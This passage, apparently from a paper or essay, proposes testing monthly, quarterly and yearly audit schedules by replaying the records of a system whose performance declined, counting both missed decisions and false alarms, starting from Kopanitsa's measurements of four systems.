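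Researchers could compare audit schedules in much the same way, without waiting years for new results. They would take the live records of a system whose performance is known to have declined, simulate monthly, quarterly and yearly audits, and count the decisions made between the start of the decline and the first audit that detected it. They should also count false alarms, because otherwise the most frequent schedule would always look best. Kopanitsa's monthly measurements of four systems would be enough for a first attempt.
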